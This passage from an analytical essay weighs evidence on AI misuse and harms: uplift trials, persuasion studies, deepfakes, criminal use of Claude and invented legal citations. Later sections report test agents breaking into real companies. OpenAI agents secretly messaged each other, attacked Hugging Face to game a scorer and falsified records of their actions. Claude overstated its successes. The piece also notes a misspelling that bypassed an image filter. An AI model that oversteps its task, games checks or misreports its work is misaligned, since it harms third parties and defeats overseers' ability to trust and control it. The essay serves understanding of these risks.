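Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a hard test of virology troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times, leading experts scored 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent. Some of the gap between the novices with AI and the models alone may be due to the models tested alone being newer, but some is presumably due to the novices.

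A model's score measures how often it answers correctly when an expert has written a precise question. An unskilled person has to work out what to ask, recognise wrong answers and carry out the right ones, and the model adds to their ability only if they then do better than they would have with a search engine. A model with a high score can therefore add very little. In Hong and colleagues' trial, using the AI more did not make people more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed it a picture of their work.

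Researchers sometimes try to infer AI's effect on people from tests of the model alone. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could choose and run specialist biology software, which normally takes expertise. Many models scored around 80 per cent at matching software to a purpose, but they did worse on realistic scenarios and had mixed success running the software. Lee and colleagues conclude that such models may make the software easier for non-experts to use. They imitated users with different levels of knowledge by varying the biological detail in the instructions, and more detail did not reliably help. The study provides useful evidence about the models, but it had no non-expert participants.

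### Hacking, and the thresholds developers set

In computer security, the model's own ability is a better guide to uplift, because the work requires no laboratory skills. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, can in principle do the whole job while its user does little more than start it.

The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its security filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. These results are informative about the models' capabilities and the risk of misalignment, but they don't show how many unskilled people could direct such a model at a target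 of their choice. The public version of Astra also refuses advanced requests of this kind.

Evidence from studies of people is limited. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an in-person hacking contest in which skilled participants gave the AI detailed technical instructions, while novices wrote poor instructions that led to errors and failed tasks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a small study of novice learning, offers more support for the idea that AI can help a beginner get started. Neither study seems to have randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI, and no randomised trial of novice hackers appears to exist.

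AI developers have to make decisions before better evidence is available. Several set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its most capable models had reached its threshold for helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. Its June system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

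These are Anthropic's judgements about its own products, and they are precautionary, at least for known weapons. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. That is a good reason for safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence than a measured effect. No published laboratory trial of novices supports either judgement.

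### Persuasion without a skilled user

Persuasion can also cause harm without a laboratory. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which. Three of the experiments used a British policy question. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

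| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the questions, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

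The AI's advantage came from its speed. It replied within a second and wrote more than five times as many words per message as the debaters had before coaching. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to human speed and shortened its messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People changed their views more when their partner made more checkable factual claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

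In these experiments, the AI held the conversation itself, following instructions that the researchers had based on earlier work about what persuades people. No one used AI to help them persuade, so the experiments do not measure how much AI adds to an unskilled person's ability. They do suggest that skill may matter less in persuasion, since someone who hands the whole conversation to an AI needs no talent for argument. If the results carried over, a member of the public would gain 8.2 points by doing so and an elite debater only 4.6, so AI would help the least skilled people most.

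It is uncertain whether these results would carry over outside the experiments. A real user would have to write the instructions and find people willing to type to a stranger for about 15 minutes, as these paid participants were. Persuading someone to change their mind about a policy, or to give up part of a £1 bonus, is also much easier than persuading them to hand over their savings. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers questioned people again 5 to 10 months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

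### Why trials lag behind the models

Nobody has published a laboratory trial in which novices used a 2026 model. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which compared the written plans of 33 biologists with doctorates, some of whom had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a significant difference, although even the best plan was not fully workable. Because the study tested experts' written plans, it doesn't show how much the model would help novices in a laboratory. There also seems to be no laboratory trial of people with some scientific training, who would resemble Aum's members more closely than undergraduates do.

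The delay comes partly from the method itself. One of the organisers of Hong and colleagues' trial describes the obstacles in a post for METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four leading models came out while the novices were still in the laboratory. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than researchers spent on one well-known set of biology test questions, so the author thinks the main constraint is a shortage of people who can run such trials well. He proposes running them about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything.

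He also warns that trials may understate the danger. It can take months for people to learn to use a new model and for other companies to build tools that make it more useful. This trial, which gave participants four hours of training in using AI, would miss those later gains.

Researchers can save time by comparing two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. The people with Fable 5 did as well in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. The pilot did not test misuse or novices, but its design is close to Zimring's comparison of bullets because it holds the people and the task constant and changes only the power of the tool. A version with novices and a harmless laboratory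 task would measure how fast uplift grows from one model to the next, which is the evidence that the reply to the weapons comparison needs.

Until someone runs such a trial, developers have to decide on safeguards without its results. The METR post argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial finds a need for them, since safeguards also take months to develop. A company that keeps control of its model can tighten the safeguards if a trial later finds more risk than expected. It can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

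## Misuse and mistakes recorded in deployed systems

Outside research trials, people choose their own aims, and nobody records most of what they do with AI. In their December 2024 WIRED article *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the risks of 2025 would come from what people did with AI, not from AI acting on its own. They counted careless use as misuse, so the prediction covers mistakes too. It held up well for 2025. In 2026 people kept misusing AI and making mistakes with it, but AI systems also broke into real companies that nobody had told them to attack.

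### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that imitates a real person. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on social media. Their makers had used Microsoft's Designer, which had safeguards against making images of real people. Narayanan and Kapoor report that misspelling her name was enough to bypass them, so making the images required no skill in photo editing or anything else.

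A much larger episode began in the last days of 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear and underwear, and it doesn't establish how many images showed a real person who had not agreed. Even if only one in a hundred did, that would be about 30,000 images.

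Free programs for making such pictures had existed for years, so the change was mostly in access. Anyone on X could request one in a public reply, without installing anything, and the picture appeared where the victim and her acquaintances might see it. This fits the models in which harm grows with the number of people who can use a tool. It does not fit well with the advice to work on people and leave the tools alone, because the quickest remedy was for xAI to restrict the feature, which it did in January.

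Fraud is harder to assess. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of his colleagues. The case shows that deepfakes can help fraudsters, but too little is known about the people behind it to tell whether they were unskilled. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts reports of AI incidents by type, found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of them in each year from 2021 to 2025. That share covers only reported incidents, and it doesn't measure how much money AI has helped people steal or how much of it they would have stolen anyway.

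### Criminals with and without skill

The best evidence on unskilled criminals comes from Anthropic, which can read what its customers ask for. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Anthropic's model Claude to develop ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), which he sold to other criminals. Anthropic thought he could not have built the important parts without Claude. The report also describes North Korean workers who got remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities. Some could not write basic code or professional English, and relied on Claude to pass the interviews and do the work.

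The same announcement's main case, a campaign of data theft and extortion, seems to show AI helping a skilled criminal, though people often cite it as another example of AI helping the unskilled. Anthropic called the criminal sophisticated. He used Claude against at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said that one sophisticated person could now do what might once have taken a team. Here AI mainly replaced accomplices, which matters because the need for helpers can limit the harm people do. In Rwanda, the killers' need for thousands of helpers was one of the few obstacles in their way.

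In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. The company attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group working for the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each attack. The group already had the skill to carry out attacks, and Claude provided labour. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes claimed to have working passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results.

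Anthropic's cases support two versions of the claim that stronger tools make people more dangerous. The ransomware seller gained a new ability, while the extortionist and the spies could do more of what they could already do. Both versions depend on how capable the model is. A model that can only write text can help with a phishing message, but running most of an intrusion requires a model that can carry out a long series of actions, which models had only recently become good at.

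None of these cases has a control group. Criminals could buy ready-made ransomware long before Claude existed, so someone who wanted to profit from it might have managed without AI. The reports are good evidence that these things happen but poor evidence of how often, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and sees only the misuse it detects in its own products. It also has commercial reasons to look vigilant and to make its model look powerful.

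### False citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court cases that look real, and lawyers who trusted these cases have been punished. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two in New York who were fined $5,000 and one in Colorado who lost his licence for a year after blaming a "legal intern" for the errors.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, is the fullest list of such cases. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It leaves out mere allegations but includes some cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was the source. The table combines counts from Charlotin and several people who follow the list, and shows the growth rates calculated from them.

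| Date | Cases listed | Cases added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 25 April 2026 | 1,352 | 5.1 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 4.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the June 2026 count comes from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The latest count, 2,184 cases, comes from the legal software company Vaquill (2026), which places 1,492 of them in the United States.

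The title of the eDiscovery Today article was right when it appeared. Since then the list has grown by a steady five cases a day, even though the models have improved and more people presumably use them for legal work. The counts fit either of two explanations. Fewer errors per filing may be roughly offset by more filings made with AI, which is consistent with the formula for mistakes. Or the limit may be how many decisions Charlotin and his correspondents can find and read in a day.

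eDiscovery Today also considered whether people had simply become better at spotting the errors. It doubted this, because in that case it would have expected many more cases from 2023 and 2024 to come to light as well. This is a weak argument. An opposing lawyer checks citations while a case is going on, and hardly anyone goes back to check the citations in a case that ended two years ago. Invented cases from 2023 that nobody noticed then will mostly stay unnoticed.

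These mistakes depend on how capable the system is. Nobody submitted a 2015 chatbot's output to a judge, because it was plainly useless for that purpose. The lawyers got into trouble with a system that was capable enough for them to trust but too unreliable to justify that trust. Further improvement could make the errors rarer and also harder to catch.

In court, an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes and a judge writes them down, but most workplaces have neither. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that an engineer had asked to review changes to a program. The project's instructions directed it to a file for one access key. The file also held other passwords, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten separate sessions over three weeks. The story comes from a company that sells monitoring software and was monitoring this assistant.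 Without that monitoring, probably nobody would have known about the leak.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Narayanan and Kapoor's gravest example predates chatbots. They write that the Dutch tax authority used an AI algorithm to identify benefit fraud by parents, that thousands of parents were wrongly accused, and that the government eventually resigned over it. This account is broadly true but overstates the algorithm's role.

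From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications without learning why they had scored highly. Not having Dutch nationality was one of the factors that raised a score. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

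The model selected parents for review, but people applying the law determined the consequences. The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a small error such as a missing receipt. It refused payment plans to parents it labelled deliberate or grossly negligent, often on little evidence. Officials also investigated entire childminding agencies and stopped payments to all the parents who used them, which did not require the model. Some families had lost their benefits years before the model existed. Courts upheld the harsh reading of the law until 2019, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

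Without the model, then, there would still have been a scandal, though it would have harmed somewhat different people and perhaps fewer of them. In this respect the case supports the critics. A crude system did terrible harm because the institution using it was powerful, which fits Marcus's distinction between power and intelligence. The case also shows that a tool's lack of intelligence does little to protect people once officials treat its output as a reason for suspicion.

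### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their models had broken into real organisations during tests of hacking ability that were supposed to be simulations. The tests did not involve products available to customers, but the organisations had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. An outside firm, Irregular, had built some of Anthropic's tests, in which Claude had to break into a made-up company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, Claude did have access, and it broke into three real organisations.

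The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, went looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs of this test it eventually noted in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software online, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, recognised that it was real and stopped.

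Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That is mostly fair for Mythos 5 and the research model, which sincerely believed they were in an exercise. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, because it carried on after recognising a real company, and changing the network settings would not fix that behaviour.

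Google's case was milder. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that in May, during a test by Irregular, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies, in one case by guessing a password. Google said that the model mistook the companies for part of the test and stopped by itself before doing further damage. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, blamed human error. Google decided it did not need to tell the public, reasoning that its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, since The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) indicates that Google learned of the May break-ins only at the end of July. Meta reported a similar case and said that its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor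 carried out an advanced attack.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Misconfiguration can't explain this incident, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out.

By the autumn, an individual researcher, and not only a large company, could cause such an accident. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes an attack on WorkOS, an American technology firm. A security researcher was testing an AI hacking tool called ARTEX when it left its test environment and copied a large quantity of WorkOS's customer data, including names, telephone numbers and support conversations. The first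 confirmed intrusion was on 25 October, and the firm noticed on 30 October, after the copying had finished. The researcher came forward and said that it was an accident and that he had deleted the data. An independent firm confirmed that his tool had carried out the attack, but nobody has publicly explained how it got out of the test environment.

WorkOS had made the intrusion easy by leaving an old internal program open to the internet with an easily guessed login. The attack therefore provides little evidence of how powerful ARTEX is. But it shows that one person can now accidentally cause the kind of break-in that had embarrassed the leading developers three months earlier, which is what the access effect would look like in practice.

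### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of the year was OpenAI's. In July the company was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. It ran tens of thousands of copies, or agents, in environments that should have been sealed, and switched off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given them began to look for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system, and some reached the internet through it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

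OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face caught the attack, contained it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found the connection four days later.

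In both investigations' accounts, the agents attacked another company to do well in a test, but the accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were seeking the solutions to their tasks. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they got the answers.

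People made many mistakes. OpenAI's staff unknowingly set impossible tasks. In May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. In early July, staff shut down the shared system, found evidence of a serious break-in and made repairs. They restarted the tests on 7 July, before incident responders had understood the message board's significance. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating.

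The agents' conduct was also a cause. METR found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The agents extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated contained small-scale falsifications. No human instruction explains any of this. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, though it stresses that an unusual combination of circumstances produced it.

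METR's report is the more independent of the two, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and let OpenAI remove confidential details. They also admitted that, while negotiating the text, they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, and these limits give little reason to doubt the main facts, which OpenAI's own account supports.

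The incident does not fit the weapons comparison neatly. It involved agents recruiting other agents, which primitive weapons cannot do. People were among the causes, as the argument for working on people requires, but none of them wanted the attack, ordered it or knew about it while it was happening. The same carelessness could not have done the same damage with a weaker model, because an agent from 2023 given an impossible task would have failed and stopped. OpenAI says that the more capable of its two models was mainly responsible, so the mistakes became more dangerous because the tool was more powerful.

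Critics can point out that nobody died and that the incident was far from the end of the world. Hugging Face's defences worked, though late, and OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the research model within days of finding the connection. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also found that giving a model ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and set-up could make it more than a hundred times less likely to break into the systems around it. That is reassuring about each use of ChatGPT, but people use ChatGPT vastly more often than OpenAI runs such tests.

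How much the attack should change someone's estimate of a catastrophe depends on what they expected before. Someone who thought that AI would never act against others without a person's instruction was wrong, and should take the larger danger more seriously. Ng expected faults that engineers would find and fix, and can reasonably see this as one of them. But the subject is no longer entirely speculative. AI systems have acted without authorisation, and the speculative part is how far this could go and whether people would still be able to stop it.

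The laboratory accident also matters for misuse, because OpenAI expects criminals to run groups of agents like these deliberately and more effectively. If OpenAI is right, the accident has shown criminals what they can aim for, and the two concerns are more closely related than their usual labels suggest.

### Counting incidents

Counting incidents year by year would be a simple way to find out whether harm grows with capability. The usual source is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from press reports. RockCyber cites the database's totals for 2024 and 2025 from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly report, and the 2023 total can be calculated from the growth rate.

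| Year | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 149 |
| 2024 | 233 |
| 2025 | 362 |

The rise has continued. According to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, the database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026. It added 148 more from May to July. The numbering of the entries implies another 109 in between, for a total of 365 in nine months. These counts are based on when entries were added, and some of the events happened earlier.

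The incident counts would probably have risen over these years even if models had not become far more capable, because many more people were using them. The rise is therefore weak evidence that harm grows with capability. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Yearly incidents grew 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025, so incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about 70 per cent. That figure is nearly worthless, since many incidents have nothing to do with ChatGPT, but it is no worse as evidence than the raw count, and it suggests the opposite conclusion.

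Reporting has changed as well. The database is a "crowd-sourced repository of media reports", as Booth (2026) puts it in TIME, so it grows when journalists become more interested in AI. It also misses incidents that nobody notices. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search old records, and the two victims it could reach had detected nothing. Totals for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The 2024 AI Index reported 123 incidents for 2023, about a sixth fewer than the later figure.

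The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. A single entry can cover a lawyer's invented citation or a scandal that ruins thousands of families. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor, and its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists break-ins at three organisations between April and July as a single event dated 1 September.

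The mix of incidents is slightly more informative than the total, because a general rise in reporting affects every type. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents that people caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, while the share caused by a system's lack of ability or reliability has fallen. Image, voice and video generators now account for about half of all reports. These trends would be expected if better tools fail less often and are more useful to people with bad intentions. But they could also reflect journalists finding deepfakes more interesting than faulty software, or errors by the language model that classified the incidents.

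To settle the matter, researchers would need a rate per use. For court filings, they could draw a random sample from every month, check all the citations, and find out which filings involved AI and which model. If one filing in a thousand contained an invented case, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten such filings, barely enough to see whether the rate had doubled. They would have to do this for each model, keep the definition of an error fixed, and record the harm each error did, since a falling rate might not mean less harm if the remaining errors were worse.

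Anthropic's review is a rare case in which the total number of uses is known. Claude broke into real systems in 6 of the 141,006 runs the company examined, or about one in 23,500. Four of those six runs were attempts at the same badly designed task. The rate applies only to tests without the usual safeguards in which Claude could have reached the internet, so multiplying it by the number of people who use Claude would not give a valid estimate of break-ins. In OpenAI's tests, about 700 agents out of tens of thousands joined one attack, partly because they had found one another's messages, so their actions were not separate events, as a rate per use assumes.

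Companies hold most of the information needed to calculate better incident rates. Manifold Security, a firm that sells protection against such incidents, has collected 59 public reports of AI agents doing harm that their operators did not intend, from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents, so the most recent months look safer than they were. Fewer than a quarter of the reports fully explained the cause. Only 12 per cent gave the exact model and version, which are needed to work out whether the more capable models are causing the harm.

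## Experiments and surveys on whether one worry displaces another

The distraction claim is partly about individual psychology. If it is right, people who become more worried about a future AI catastrophe should care less about today's harms. Researchers can test this by alarming people about one danger and measuring how much they worry about another.

### The finite pool of worry

The *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, which psychologists named long before anyone applied it to AI, holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer in 1991. Others, including the Climate Institute in *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change*, credit the psychologist Elke Weber, who did the most to apply the idea to the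 environment.

Weber (2006) argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* that people protect themselves from a danger when they feel alarmed, and that statistics alone rarely alarm them. Few people had personally suffered from global warming, so she suggested helping them to picture its consequences. But she warned campaigners that this might reduce concern about other risks, which is much the same fear that critics have about extinction stories.

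Weber also used the hypothesis to explain why American concern about climate change dropped after the attacks of September 2001 and again during the financial crisis of 2008. "We only have so much attention and worry to go around," she said, as quoted in Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*. These two episodes are weak evidence that worry is limited, because the drops could have other causes. A recession, for instance, makes climate policy harder to afford, which gives people a motive to doubt that they need it.

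### Alexander's test cases

Scott Alexander doubted that worries usually compete. Some of his readers had defended Acemoglu's article by arguing that public interest in AI is a limited budget, and that Acemoglu wanted to spend more of it on present harms. In July 2021, Alexander replied in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* with a list of parallel arguments that he thought nobody would make. They included these:

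- Instead of worrying about police brutality, worry about police who fake evidence.
- Instead of worrying about Republican obstruction in Congress, worry about new COVID variants in poor countries.
- Instead of worrying about nuclear war, worry about the civil war in Ethiopia.
- Instead of worrying about pandemic preparedness, worry about people dying of pneumonia now.

Concerns about police brutality and faked evidence are complements, because people who hear about one kind of police abuse become readier to believe in the other. Concern about obstruction in Congress barely affects concern about COVID variants, and vice versa. The two topics compete for newspaper columns only in the sense that vineyards and space programmes compete for land and labour. The nuclear war and pandemic examples are the closest to AI, since each pairs a speculative disaster with a smaller harm that is already happening.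 Alexander concluded, sarcastically, that near-term and long-term AI risk must be the only two topics in the entire intellectual universe that substitute for each other.

Several readers pointed out that people had made the pandemic argument all the time in early 2020, when commentators told the public to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. Others had often heard that humanity should fix the Earth before going to Mars. So Alexander was wrong to say that nobody argues this way. But people can claim a trade-off where none exists, and the flu example weakens the case for putting familiar harms first, because the coronavirus turned out to be worse than flu.

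A better reply was that whether one worry displaces another depends on what is scarce. The Senate has limited time for debate, so debating one bill leaves less time for others, whereas philosophy students talking late at night have time for many worries. Another reader added that a topic crowds out others only if it takes up a large share of attention, which long-term AI risk did not do in 2021. That defence is weaker now, because by late 2023 the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, as *Big bang, low bar* notes.

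Another objection was that talk of superintelligence, which sounds silly to many people, might discredit everyone who worries about AI. This would hurt the campaign against present harms even if the public had unlimited attention.

Alexander thought the case for a trade-off was stronger for money. A charity with a fixed budget for disability has to choose between looking for cures and supporting disabled people now. But he argued that the money for long-term AI work came from donors who cared about existential risk, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, or from Elon Musk. He thought that if the fund gave up on AI, it would probably turn to pandemics or nuclear war, and that neither donor would switch to algorithmic bias. This is plausible, but it rests on his judgement of a few donors in 2021 rather than on measurement.

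In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued more generally that people should assume claims of distraction are false unless they have a specific reason to believe them. In his view, learning about a new danger of a technology rarely makes its other dangers seem milder. He allowed some exceptions, since politicians can concentrate on only a few things, a hostile critic who hears five arguments may attack the weakest and ignore the rest, and anyone with a fixed budget for reducing harm has to divide it. He also said that some remedies work on today's systems but would fail on stronger ones.

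Mowshowitz suspected that concern about present harms had hurt work on extinction risk more than the reverse. He thought campaigns about the ethics of present AI had made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials were harder to reach about extinction. This is an advocate's impression of Washington, but it suggests that either worry could displace the other.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

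Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Their three online experiments included 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants were divided into four groups. One read about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, each through five headlines with short opening texts. The control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ between groups in topic but not in quality or sensationalism.

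Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked about AI's *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be able to cause, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed two things together, so the second experiment asked separately about *likelihood*, meaning the chance of each outcome within ten years, and *impact*, meaning how significant the outcome would be if it happened. The third experiment asked about all three measures.

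The table shows estimates of how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted P-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
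| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If people had a fixed amount of worry, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. Instead, six of the seven estimates for immediate risks rose, though only one increase is significant after adjustment. Mowshowitz concluded from the results that warnings about extinction clearly raise concern about present harms. The first experiment supports his conclusion, but the third and largest does not reliably support it.

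The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This is the effect we would expect if the distraction claim were true, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment found a small rise instead, and its figures imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, although the designs differed: participants in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. A small displacement effect on perceived impact remains possible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with the third experiment.

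Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained among the most pressing concerns even for people who had just read five items about catastrophe.

The paper's title is firmer than its results section, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction and calls the effects on immediate harms mixed. Hoes was careful in her summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

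Narayanan welcomed the paper and admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, although he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from an effect on the groups that lobby for policy. He thought the feared distraction had not happened among those groups either, because campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work even while refusing to cooperate. His change of mind carries some weight because he is a prominent critic and the argument favoured his side, but his claim about lobbying needs separate evidence.

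### What the experiments leave open

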